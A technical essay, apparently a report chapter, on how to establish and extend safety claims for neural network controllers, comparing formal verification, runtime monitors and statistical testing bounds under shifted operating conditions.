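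The states fall into three groups, according to what the next action can change. In the first, the aircraft can still escape later whatever it does now. In the second, the critical states, it can escape only if it acts correctly now. In the third, no action guarantees escape. If the network acts correctly in every critical state, no run can pass from the first two groups into the third. Checking single actions is therefore enough to prove safety for all time, for the same reason that a barrier function needs only a one-step condition.

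The researchers divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes and found that only 185,000, less than 1 per cent, could contain critical states. A solver proved 21,400 of those safe, about 12 per cent. In more than 90 per cent of the others, it found a counterexample, a state in which the network's acceleration fell outside the safe limits. Most of the proofs therefore failed because of the controller, and the solver left only a small share of the cubes undecided. The limits were cautious approximations, so some counterexamples may be harmless. A real counterexample means that a worst-case intruder could force a collision, though an ordinary intruder might never do so.

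Only 9.9 per cent of randomly chosen encounters entered a critical cube. Genin and colleagues count this as good news, and for average risk it is. But it also means that about 900 of every 1,000 random test runs never reach a decision that matters, so almost any controller would pass them.

### Following a set of states through time

Forward reachability, the kind of proof the first section described, starts from a box of initial states instead of from the collisions. At each time step, the verifier bounds the network's actions over the current set of states, uses the plant model to calculate where those states and actions can lead, and encloses the result in a new set. The proof requires that none of the calculated sets touch the unsafe states.

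The enclosures tend to grow because a crude verifier ignores how the valve counteracts the level, which is also why the formula for λ gave far too high a value in the last section. For example, when the tank is under the classical controller with a feed rate of 0.6 and starting levels from 0.5 to 0.6, every real run sinks towards 0.5. But the verifier includes the case where the highest level occurs with the narrowest valve opening, so its enclosure widens by 4.8 per cent in the first step, while the true range narrows by the same percentage. After 97 steps the calculated upper limit passes the overflow level of 1.5, although no run rises above 0.6. Halving the starting range delays this crossing by only about 15 steps.

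Better tools track the relation between level and opening as well as the set, but they always lose some of that relation over many steps with a real network. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) explain in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* that running the controller and plant for k steps is like running one network that is k times as deep, so the bounds loosen and the memory needed grows. They reduce both problems by calculating the sets in stages and by further training an already trained controller to tighten its bounds. They also allow different controllers for different starting regions.

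| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best of five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | 15 | 4 |

In simulations from ten million sampled starts, the new controllers stayed safe for the full 500 steps of a run. For the quadrotor in space, however, simulation is the only evidence of safety after step 15. Verification also came with a lower reward in lane following, where the verified controller earned 214 and the best unverified one earned 383.

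Another annual competition tests closed-loop tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to the same 12 systems as in 2025, each with at most 12 state variables. Most claims covered between 1 and 20 seconds of operation. One tool, CORA, proved after 33 seconds of calculation that a 12-variable quadrotor reaches its target height within five seconds and stays there. But it reached no answer for a spacecraft with only four variables and a 40-second horizon. The simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set "explodes over time".

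Two other results show how much verification depends on the controller's training and the size of the starting region. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation controller trained in the ordinary way, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the team had cut the range of starting values in each of four variables to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original region.

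Even a successful proof can leave out states that lie between the ones it covers. VerticalCAS, one of the 12 systems, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The starting states cover a four-foot range of relative heights but only four rates of descent: 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. If the pilot always chooses the middle one of the permitted accelerations, CORA proves the aircraft safe for ten seconds at the two lower rates and finds collisions at the two higher ones. A claim about 21 feet per second would still be a transfer claim, because the proof doesn't cover that rate, and CORA finds collisions at a rate only 4.5 feet per second higher.

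### Verifying a learned certificate

A certificate, such as the barrier functions of the last section, avoids the growing sets because its conditions concern only one step. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove that a spacecraft docks with another without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. They trained a second network V, with two hidden layers of 30 units, as a barrier function whose dividing value is 1 instead of 0. To prove that the spacecraft also arrives, they required every step from a state where V is at most 1 to either lower V by at least a fixed amount ε or reach the docking area. A run that starts where V is at most 1 therefore stays safe and eventually docks.

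A simple filter in front of the network assigns a high value to every unsafe state, so V is automatically above 1 there. A verifier searches for counterexamples to the other conditions. The researchers add each counterexample and some nearby points to the training data, retrain both networks and verify again, repeating this until the verifier finds none.

Each query still has to cover the controller, the spacecraft's motion and V at two successive states, so both networks must stay small. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 units. In 12 hours, the method could certify starting points up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but not up to 4 metres. Mandal and colleagues certified a larger region by chaining certificates, so that each controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous one already covers. Five stages extended the proof to 11 metres in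 a little over nine hours.

The guarantee holds indefinitely, but it gives no useful deadline for docking. The proof requires V to fall by at least ε at each step, and ε is one ten-millionth, so V could take ten million steps to fall by one unit. In simulation, controllers of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps.

### When the controller sees through a camera

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives the state directly. A controller that works from camera images adds another unknown, since no equation gives the picture a camera will take from a given position. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, replace the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the state and a few numbers representing lighting and other surroundings. The verifier can then bound the combined behavior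 of the generator, controller and vehicle for every value of those numbers.

Verifying every starting state would take too much computation, so Ma and colleagues verify a random sample and add a statistical margin. If all 1,000 sampled states pass, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95.7 per cent of starting states are safe over the chosen horizon. They tried the method on simulated aircraft landing, simulated lane following and a small physical car.

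The guarantee depends on the assumption that every image the real camera could take is within a fixed distance of one the generator can produce for the same state. A collection of photographs can refute this assumption but cannot prove it, because the collection may be missing some conditions, such as low sun on a wet runway.

### Carrying a proof over to a learned policy

With logic-based methods, an engineer first proves that a whole family of actions is safe, without analysing a particular controller, and then determines whether the learned controller stays within that family. The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and a computer checks them.

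For the tank, the family could contain every valve opening that keeps the next level at 1 or below:

opening ≥ (feed rate − 50 × (1 − level)) / 1.2

At least one valve opening is always permitted, because a fully open valve drains 1.2 and the feed rate is at most 1. So if the level starts at 1 or below and the controller always chooses a permitted opening, the level never exceeds 1, however long the tank runs and whatever neural network makes the choice.

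In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) make the comparison in advance by turning the family into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs and checking it for every state in which the safety proof applies. The condition is an open-loop property, but because of the earlier proof it implies closed-loop safety without a time limit. The properties previously proved for ACAS Xu lacked that link to closed-loop safety. The faulty tank network would fail the check because at level 0.99 and feed rate 0.58 the valve opening must be at least 0.07, but the network shuts the valve.

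Most network verifiers cannot handle squares and products, which usually appear in conditions for moving vehicles, for instance in a braking distance. Teuber and colleagues therefore also developed a way to break such conditions into linear pieces without losing any cases. Their method lists all the regions where a network fails, and engineers can then retrain the network in those regions or assign them to a fallback controller.

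The comparison can also happen during operation. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, derive two monitors from the proof. A controller monitor removes every action outside the family before the learned policy chooses. In the tank, it would force the faulty network to open the valve just below level 1, preventing the overflow. A model monitor checks after each step whether the plant model allows the observed change. The safety theorem applies to the learned policy, during and after training, as long as the model monitor finds no mismatch.

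### A proof about the model

Every result in this section faces the first section's objection that a proof holds only for the model it uses. Wu and colleagues, for example, verify their quadrotors against neural networks that approximate the physics. The controller in a proof is also partly a model, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, while a computer rounds them. Ladner and colleagues had to change their rules in 2026 because rounding could let contradictory answers to the same question both count as correct.

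The objection is right, but it applies equally to simulation, and a proof at least has its assumptions written down. The proof reduces an open-ended question about untested states to whether the plant ever moves in a way the model excludes. Engineers can test for this on the plant before it enters service, and a model monitor can keep testing for it afterwards.

The monitor detects a mismatch only after it has affected the plant, so the system needs enough margin to survive at least one bad step. The proof also does not cover what happens after detection. Fulton and Platzer then let the learner take any action and reward it for returning to states that the model describes. This reduced the number of unsafe states in their experiments, but it does not guarantee safety.

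The monitor can also detect a mismatch between the model and the tank only when it affects the tank's level. With a feed rate of 1 and the valve fully open, the level falls by 0.004 per step in a clean tank and rises by 0.008 in one with a half-blocked outlet, so a sensor that can resolve that difference reveals the blockage at once. With the valve shut, both tanks fill at the same rate, and the monitor can't detect the blockage. An engineer who relies on the monitor should have the valve open fully from time to time, when the tank level is low, to check whether the outlet still drains as the model assumes.

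## Extending test results to new operating conditions by statistics

Proofs for whole regions require too much computation as the number of variables grows, but random testing remains practical. Engineers draw starting states at random, each as often as they expect the controller to meet it, and count the failures. They can use the count to bound the average failure rate over all starting states, however many variables the state has and however abruptly the network behaves, but not to show that any particular state is safe.

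Random starts also leave no regular gaps where a fault could be missed. The tank's grid, with a spacing of 0.1, missed the faulty band of feed rates between 0.55 and 0.59. If starts are drawn uniformly at random from the square, about 2.6 per cent of them lead to an overflow in that band, so random testing would find one after about 40 runs on average.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a random start leads to a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance:

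(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the engineers retrain the tank's network to remove the faulty band, then simulate 30,000 random starts without an overflow, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 1 in 10,000. This means that if p were any higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would finish without an overflow. A single overflow would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

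The calculation assumes that the engineers finalized the controller before the test, that the starting states follow the distribution the controller will meet in service, and that the simulator gets every outcome right.

The bound still allows a small patch of starting states from which the tank always overflows, like the one in the first section, though here it could be only 0.01 on a side. If an operator always started the tank inside that patch, it would overflow every time.

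### Compared with the rates for aircraft

A failure that could destroy a large aircraft must occur, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. If the tank's time step is one minute, the 30,000 runs add up to 50,000 hours, which supports a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per hour, 60,000 times the aviation figure. Supporting the aviation figure by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft. A thousand simulators running at a hundred times real speed could do it in three and a half years, but nobody could show that the simulators were accurate to one part in a billion.

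EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 issue of its concept paper, explains that under existing practice, engineers calculate random failure rates only for hardware and rely on disciplined development to keep errors out of flight software. Where a safety assessment of machine learning has to be quantitative, EASA wants them to use measured performance to make a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs.

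Designers often use redundancy to try to close the gap between the reliability that tests can show and the reliability required. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) develop safety arguments for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assume the highest level of criticality, and their design has cameras on the nose and both wings. If three channels failed independently, each once in 10,000 landings, all three would fail together once in a trillion landings. But low sun or an unusual runway marking could mislead all three networks at once. EASA therefore asks for checks that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. Testing cannot settle this for very rare failures, because confirming a joint failure rate of one in a billion takes three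 billion trials without a joint failure, as many as confirming the same rate for a single channel.

### Two corrections for a changed distribution

Suppose that after the test the plant changes its production schedule, and the tank starts from some states more often. The physics and the controller stay the same, so the same starting states lead to failure, but they may come up more often. Engineers can correct the bound in two standard ways, depending on what they know about the change.

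One correction uses the largest ratio B between the new and the old frequency of any state. The new failure probability is a sum over the failing states, and each term has grown by a factor of at most B, so:

p_new ≤ B × p_old

If no state has become more than 50 times as frequent, the tank's bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.005.

The other correction uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of states. The failing states are one such set, so:

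p_new ≤ p_old + TV

With a total variation distance of 0.02, the bound is 0.0201. Almost all of it comes from the shift, and the test of 30,000 runs hardly matters any more. Further clean runs repair the bound in one case but not in the other:

| Clean runs | Unchanged distribution | No state over 50 times as frequent | Total variation distance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0201 |
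| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.02001 |
| 1.5 million | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 0.020002 |

A real change can reach the total variation bound, even though the bound looks pessimistic. Suppose 98 per cent of starts remain spread over the square and the other 2 per cent now fall inside the bad patch, perhaps because operators have adopted a new filling routine. The total variation distance is 0.02, and the tank overflows in 2.01 per cent of runs. States in the patch are now about 200 times as frequent as before, so an engineer who could rule out any ratio above 50 could rule out this case.

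The ratio correction gives no bound if the new schedule includes feed rates of 1.1, which the old one never produced, because B is then infinite. The total variation distance still gives a bound, by counting every start at those feed rates as a possible failure.

Engineers seldom know either number, because new conditions have usually produced little data when someone must decide whether to operate in them. EASA asks applicants to record operating data so they can assess a shift later. Engineers who know the new distribution and trust the simulator need neither correction, because they can simulate 30,000 new starting states drawn from that distribution. The corrections are more useful for tests on real equipment, which are too expensive to repeat.

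Neither correction covers a change in the plant itself. If an outlet becomes half blocked, many more starts can lead to an overflow while B stays at 1 and the total variation distance at 0.

### Bounds from learning theory

The zero-failure bound requires starting states that were not used in training. Researchers in learning theory study whether a bound can be derived from the training runs themselves. Those runs are biased evidence, because training selects weights that do well on them.

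A small case shows the cost of the selection. Suppose engineers have K candidate controllers, run all of them from the same n random starts, and choose one that never fails. A controller with failure probability p passes by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that any bad candidate passes is at most K times as large. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

p ≤ ln(K/0.05) / n

For 100 candidates and 30,000 starts, the bound increases modestly, from 0.0001 to 0.00025. Training, however, chooses among every setting of the weights that the computer can represent. With 4,417 weights of 32 bits each, the tank's network has 2^141,344 possible settings, and the formula gives a failure probability of at most 3.3. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no probability exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information.

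Compressing a network can improve such bounds. Storing each weight in 4 bits, for example, would reduce the bound to 0.41, which is no longer vacuous but still useless for safety.

The classical theory replaces the number of candidates with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. EASA prints a version of the resulting bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the n training examples and the expected error in operation:

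gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here δ is the accepted probability of an unlucky training set. Suppose d equals the number of weights in the network, 4,417. This assumption is generous because the proven limits on d for such networks are higher. With n = 30,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 0.62. Getting it below 0.0001 would take about ten trillion training examples.

The formula also assumes that the examples are an independent random sample from the operating distribution. This assumption suits supervised learning but not reinforcement learning, where the controller's own actions influence which states it meets. Those actions change throughout training, so the training runs are not a random sample of how the finished controller behaves. Whether the tank overflows also depends on 100 successive uses of the network, which makes the family of possible outcomes more complex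 than the network alone.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's paper nevertheless asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and then for evidence from the test data that the bounds hold. It outlines how the result could enter a safety assessment:

1. Define the error so that it reflects the hazard. For the tank, the error would be an overflow and not, for instance, a departure from the ideal valve opening.
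2. Measure that error during development and add the generalisation gap, to estimate the error in operation.
3. Translate the estimate into a probability for each kind of failure, and add margins to the performance requirements.
4. If the margins become too large to accept, constrain the learning process to get a tighter bound, or change the design of the surrounding system.
5. Find the parts of the operational design domain where errors are unusually high, and restrict or protect operation there.

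The last step is necessary because these errors are, as EASA warns, "quantities on average", so a network could satisfy the bound and still fail at every state in a small region of its domain.

Drawing on a 2020 report it wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, EASA accepts that bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. In the meantime, it allows applicants to derive bounds from a separate test set. These bounds do not depend on the network's complexity, but they require a large test set in addition to the training data.

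Test results are valid only while the test data stay separate from the model's development. EASA says that going back to improve a model after testing may invalidate the test set, so the team may need a new one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a second joint report by EASA and Daedalean, allows a team to evaluate several models on one test set if it controls the process carefully. As the formula for K candidates shows, this control requires the team to decide on the candidates in advance and count all of them, including those it discards.

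### Whether the bounds are tight enough

Daedalean tried the approach on a working system in which a neural network finds a runway in a camera image and ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the work in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They found that classical bounds are usually too loose to guarantee anything about deep networks. Newer methods give tighter bounds, but these are still far below measured performance. One guaranteed just over 5 per cent accuracy for an image classifier that scored 65 per cent on validation data. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore advise deriving the actual performance bounds from a large test set and using model-complexity theory mainly to detect networks too complex for their data.

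In their worked example, the network estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline, and the team divided each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. With a million test images, the true average of each scaled error would lie within 0.03 of the measured average, with a one-in-ten-million chance that an unlucky test set would make this bound wrong. The team did not have a million test images, so they took the errors from a smaller validation set and assumed, "optimistically" in their own word, that a million images would give the same values. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

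A bound of 0.03 is tight, but it depends on assumptions that a reviewer should question. The calculation treats the images as independent, although successive frames of one approach show nearly the same scene. If an approach lasts three minutes, 46 hours contain only about 900 approaches. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. The measured errors roughly did, but they departed from it mostly at the extremes. Large errors are the ones that endanger an aircraft, and a tight bound on the average error does little to rule them out.

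Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of the calculation because the errors there were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data. Including it would have shifted the estimated glide slope, the aircraft's angle of descent to the runway. Leaving it out is reasonable when demonstrating the method, but in a safety case it would remove the most informative result, since the bias would affect every approach to that runway. If new runways resemble that one, the relevant sample size is the number of runways, which is far below a million.

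EASA also commissioned a two-year study from a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) covers three applications: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. It warns that some complexity measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on them may perform worse on new data.

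The MLEAP Consortium found that generalisation bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. This is mildly encouraging for control, where networks are often small. But a bound that is precise by machine learning standards can still be far too loose for safety. A gap of 0.01 would be excellent for a speech transcriber with a target word error rate of 10 per cent. For the tank, it is a hundred times the bound from 30,000 runs without a failure. When engineers can easily simulate a learned controller, fresh test runs are clearly better evidence than generalisation bounds.

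The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with other analyses, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios and conformal prediction.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statistical allowance to any forecast, however crude. For the tank, suppose the engineers forecast the margin of an untested start by interpolating between the 121 grid points. They can calibrate the forecast as follows:

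1. Run 999 fresh random starts, and for each one subtract the true margin from the forecast.
2. Sort the 999 differences and call the tenth largest q.
3. For a new start, claim that the true margin is at least the forecast minus q.

If q is 0.15 and the forecast for a new start is 0.5, the engineers can claim a margin of at least 0.35. This claim is right with a probability of at least 99 per cent if the new start comes from the same distribution as the other 999. The new start's difference is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The claim fails only if that difference is among the ten largest, which has a probability of at most 1 per cent.

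The argument works for any controller and any forecast, without a Lipschitz constant. Its only assumption is that the 1,000 starts are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come up in any order. But the 99 per cent is an average over all starts. If 2 per cent of starts have a forecast below 0.3, all the wrong claims could fall in this group. Half the claims in the group would then be wrong, and these are the starts where the tank is closest to overflowing. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating the group separately, with another 999 starts drawn from it.

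Several versions deal with shifted conditions, and each needs something in place of exchangeability:

- If the engineers know how much more frequent each state has become, they can weight the calibration runs accordingly. This uses up data quickly. If the tank now starts only in one-fiftieth of the square, about 20 of the 999 runs are relevant, and a 99 per cent claim needs at least 99.
- If they know only a limit on the shift, the two earlier corrections apply to the rate of wrong claims. A total variation distance of 0.02 raises it from 1 to 3 per cent. A ratio of up to 50 could raise it to 50 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent under such a ratio, they would need at least 4,999 calibration runs and would have to set q to the largest difference found.
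- If they can observe the true margin after each run, they can raise q after every wrong claim and lower it slightly after every right one. Over a long period the rate of wrong claims then approaches the target, even if conditions keep changing.

The last version suits the tank fairly well, because a wrong claim usually means a peak higher than forecast rather than an overflow. The engineers can therefore learn from their errors without much harm while the drift is slow. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it gives no protection in the first run after an outlet suddenly blocks.

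### Weighting small cells by expected use

A single failure rate conceals where the tests took place. Engineers can keep that information by dividing the input space into cells and estimating a failure probability p_i for each. If w_i is the share of future starts that will fall in cell i, the overall failure probability is:

p = Σ w_i p_i

The set of shares is called the operational profile. Suppose the engineers divide the tank's square into 100 cells with sides of 0.1 and run 300 random starts in each, again 30,000 in total, without an overflow. The chance of such a clean result is at most exp(−300 × Σ p_i). By the earlier reasoning, the engineers have 95 per cent confidence that all 100 failure probabilities together add up to no more than 0.01. The overall failure probability is therefore at most 0.01 times the largest share:

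- With equal use of all cells, the largest share is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0001, as before.
- If half of all starts fall in one cell, the bound is 0.005.
- If every start falls in one cell, the bound is 0.01.

When the production schedule changes, the engineers can recalculate the bound from the new shares without running another test. They can also see where more tests would help most. If one cell will receive half the starts, extra tests there reduce the bound far more than tests spread over the square.

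The method assumes that the engineers know what share of future starts will fall in each cell, and that starts within each cell will be spread as they were in the tests. The bad patch with sides of 0.01 fills 1 per cent of a cell, so 300 random starts in that cell would miss it about one time in twenty. If the tests miss it and the plant later starts only inside the patch, the true failure probability is 1, although the calculated bound is 0.01. Smaller cells reduce this risk but need more tests.

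Statistical methods that divide an image classifier's input space into small cells usually assume that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer, so samples around one labelled image can represent the whole cell. A controller seldom has only one correct action, so engineers have to judge each cell by complete closed-loop runs.

Some cells are hard to fill with data even when there are few variables. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the aircraft's position relative to the runway into 1,000 cells, and their training and validation data fell in about 700 of them. The empty cells corresponded to dangerous flight situations, where data is difficult to collect.

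For a cell with no tests, the only certain upper bound on the failure probability is 1. If untested cells made up 0.1 per cent of operation, they would add 0.001 to the overall bound, which is ten times the bound obtained for the tank from 30,000 runs without a failure. Simulation can provide tests for these cells, but there are few real flights to check it against.

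## Which similarity assumptions fail first when conditions shift

Operating conditions change for ordinary reasons, such as a supplier altering the feed, a valve wearing, or an airline adding a mountain route. The controller stays the same, but the argument for its safety may fail because it relies on assumptions that the engineers could check only in the old conditions. The argument depends mostly on six assumptions. The table ranks them by danger, based on how easily a shift breaks each assumption, whether anyone can see the break during operation, and how much of the safety claim depends on that assumption.

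| Assumption, most dangerous first | How easily a shift breaks it | Whether operators can see the break | What falls with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state includes every variable that matters | Easily | Rarely, from the readings alone | Every kind of evidence |
| The simulator or model is still accurate | Easily | Only by comparing predictions with events | Every result from simulation or proof |
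| Distance in a learned representation reflects danger | Easily | Rarely | Every claim that uses that distance |
| The old Lipschitz constant still holds | Fairly easily near switching points, saturation and contact | Rarely, before a near miss | Part of the covered domain |
| The controller does not steer itself into unfamiliar states | Less easily, if the closed loop recovers from errors | Usually, in the state readings | Claims based on single actions |
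| New conditions overlap the old ones | Very easily | Usually, by a range check | Statistical bounds |

This order is a judgement, because each available experiment tests only one or two of the assumptions, and the systems differ. A missing variable comes first because it undermines proofs, simulations and failure counts together while the readings look normal. Overlap is the easiest assumption to break, since almost any new production schedule includes some state that the old one never did. It comes last because engineers can compare the new schedule with the tested states before the plant starts, and then run the missing tests. Someone whose evidence is mainly a failure count should move overlap up, and someone who measures distance in physical variables can drop the learned representation from the ranking.

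### Variables missing from the state

Suppose the tank's supplier switches from water to a syrup that drains half as fast, and no sensor measures the change. The tank starts at level 0.8 with a feed rate of 1, and the controller opens the valve fully above level 0.75. Water drains faster than it flows in, so the level never exceeds 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.7. Syrup drains at only 0.6, so the level climbs by 0.008 per step and the tank overflows at step 88.

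As with the blocked outlet, the distance between the two starts is zero, so no finite Lipschitz constant can account for a 0.7 difference in their margins. More tests with water would not help either.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated robots that perform tasks such as reaching a target without hitting obstacles, while gravity, mass, friction and other physical parameters vary from one episode to the next. One experiment compared training with fixed parameters to training with varying ones. Averaged over six standard algorithms, the simpler robot's return fell from 25.87 with fixed parameters to 16.49 with varying ones, and its cost, which measures safety violations, rose from 18.0 to 38.41.

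The algorithms received the parameter values as inputs, so this result applies to variables that someone has already found and measured. Once a variable is in the state, the controller still has to learn to handle it, and the safety case has to cover another dimension. For the tank, adding thickness as a third variable would raise the number of tests from 100 to 1,000.

Those who think hidden variables are manageable would infer them from the system's motion. Kwon and colleagues propose a shield that does this by fitting a weighted combination of learned functions to the latest observed steps. The weights describe the current dynamics, and the shield uses them to predict where each candidate action would lead. In training, the parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. In tests at 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, with extra obstacles, the shielded controllers balanced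 return and violations better than standard algorithms that were given the true values. The shield's predictions were also nearly as accurate as those of models given the true values.

This is good evidence for variables that stay constant during a run and soon have a visible effect on the motion. In the tank, the difference between syrup and water shows only when the valve is open, because both fill it at the same rate. The shield also spends the first 100 steps of each episode, which is a whole run for the tank, collecting data to calibrate its error margin. The paper warns of "false confidence" when the training data for the learned functions poorly cover extreme dynamics.

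Engineers can look for a missing state variable before deployment by running the plant twice from the same readings and changing everything else they can between runs, such as the batch of feed, the season or the age of the valve. If the margins differ by more than sensor noise can explain, the state is missing a variable. For example, from level 0.8 and feed rate 0.7, water drains but syrup rises to 1.0 after 100 steps, so this test would reveal the difference without an overflow. Even if every pair of runs matches, the state could still be missing a variable that nobody thought to change.

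### Errors in the simulator or model

A model can go wrong because it is missing a variable. It can also have wrong equations, wrong constants or coarse time steps, which engineers can correct once they find them. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found several such errors in a highway driving simulator. They proved that a car obeying certain rules never hits the car in front, then checked neural networks trained in the simulator against those rules.

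One mismatch is that braking always slows a moving car in the written specification, but in the configuration used for the supplied controllers, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore accelerates to 15 when told to brake. The simulator also let the car brake at full strength every time, although the specification allows weaker brakes. The cars ahead hardly ever braked hard.

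Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with a true brake action, and it performed flawlessly in its own simulator. They then made the car in front brake hard and gave the controlled car only the minimum braking strength. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all of which began in states where correct braking would have prevented a crash. Because the experiment changed the traffic and the brakes together, it does not show how much each contributed to the crashes.

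Simulators can also overestimate the danger. With a second network, Prebet and colleagues found crashes that happened even if the controlled car braked as hard as it could, 181 in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car. Their proof rules out such crashes, which were caused by the simulator's time step. If a simulator holds speed constant within each step and a car brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, the simulator overestimates the stopping distance of 90 metres by 1.5 metres at ten steps per second and by 0.15 metres at a hundred. With finer steps, the false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

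A safety filter, like a controller, can fail when its model is wrong. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a safety critic, a network that estimates whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over the next fraction of a second. One version predicted the robot's next state with a standard physics model. On uneven ground with strong pushes, its safety estimate at one point fell to about 0.5 when the true next state scored close to 1, and the filter made needless corrections. The opposite error would have hidden a real fall. A version that learned the effect of actions directly from data handled pushes and rough ground better, but frequent random errors in the actions worse.

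The best evidence that model errors are manageable comes from the highway study. When a shield allowed the first network only actions the proof permits, crashes behind the braking car fell from 996 to none in 1,000 runs. But the method normally includes Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, and the simulator differed from the model so often that this monitor would have switched off the shield in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced the monitor to a check that the current state lies in the region the proof covers. With that change, nothing checks during operation that the cars move as the proof assumes.

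On any plant, engineers can test the model by running the full model monitor during ordinary operation, before the learned controller takes over, and counting the alarms. Frequent alarms mean the model is wrong. Engineers should also take the runs with the smallest margins, replay them on the real plant, and repeat the simulated ones with a time step one-tenth as long.

### Distances in learned representations

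A network that compresses the state learns from its training data which differences between states matter. After conditions shift, the learned distance between two states may fail to reflect a difference that has become dangerous.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests a shield that relies on such a representation. The controller adapts to a new task by taking its recent history as input, while its weights stay fixed. The shield uses the representation to estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and makes an action less likely if its estimated cost exceeds the remaining safety budget. In three environments, the test tasks were outside the training range, with goals and obstacles near the edges instead of the centre. In the other two, simulated animals had to run at new target speeds within the training range.

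| Environment | Test tasks | Cost per episode, without and with shield | Error in predicted representation | Local sensitivity of cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | Outside range | 1.66, 0.87 | 0.0025 | 229 |
| Point robot | Outside range | 4.0, 2.99 | 0.0077 | 14.1 |
| Car robot | Outside range | 2.95, 2.37 | 0.0091 | 13.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Inside range | 1.84, 0.35 | 0.0460 | 0.87 |
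| Ant | Inside range | 1.34, 0.34 | 0.0048 | 10.4 |

Sensitivity, the change in estimated cost per unit of distance in the representation, varies by a factor of more than 250 across the five environments. In the dark room, an average error of 0.0025 changed the estimated cost by 0.36. In the half-cheetah task, an error 18 times as large changed it by only 0.04. Kwon and colleagues treat sensitivity as a rough diagnostic, because dividing by a very small distance can inflate it and cost scales differ between environments. Even so, an engineer who used one "close enough" distance for all five environments would be accepting very different changes in estimated cost.

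The largest prediction error occurred in the half-cheetah task, which was inside the training range, so being within that range does not guarantee that a task is represented accurately. In that task, the shield cut the cost by 81 per cent, but the return also fell from 253 to 154. A stricter version, which removed every action whose estimated cost was too high whenever a lower-cost action was available, raised both return and cost. With a hard threshold, a small error can determine whether an action is removed, whereas the softer shield changes the action's probability only gradually.

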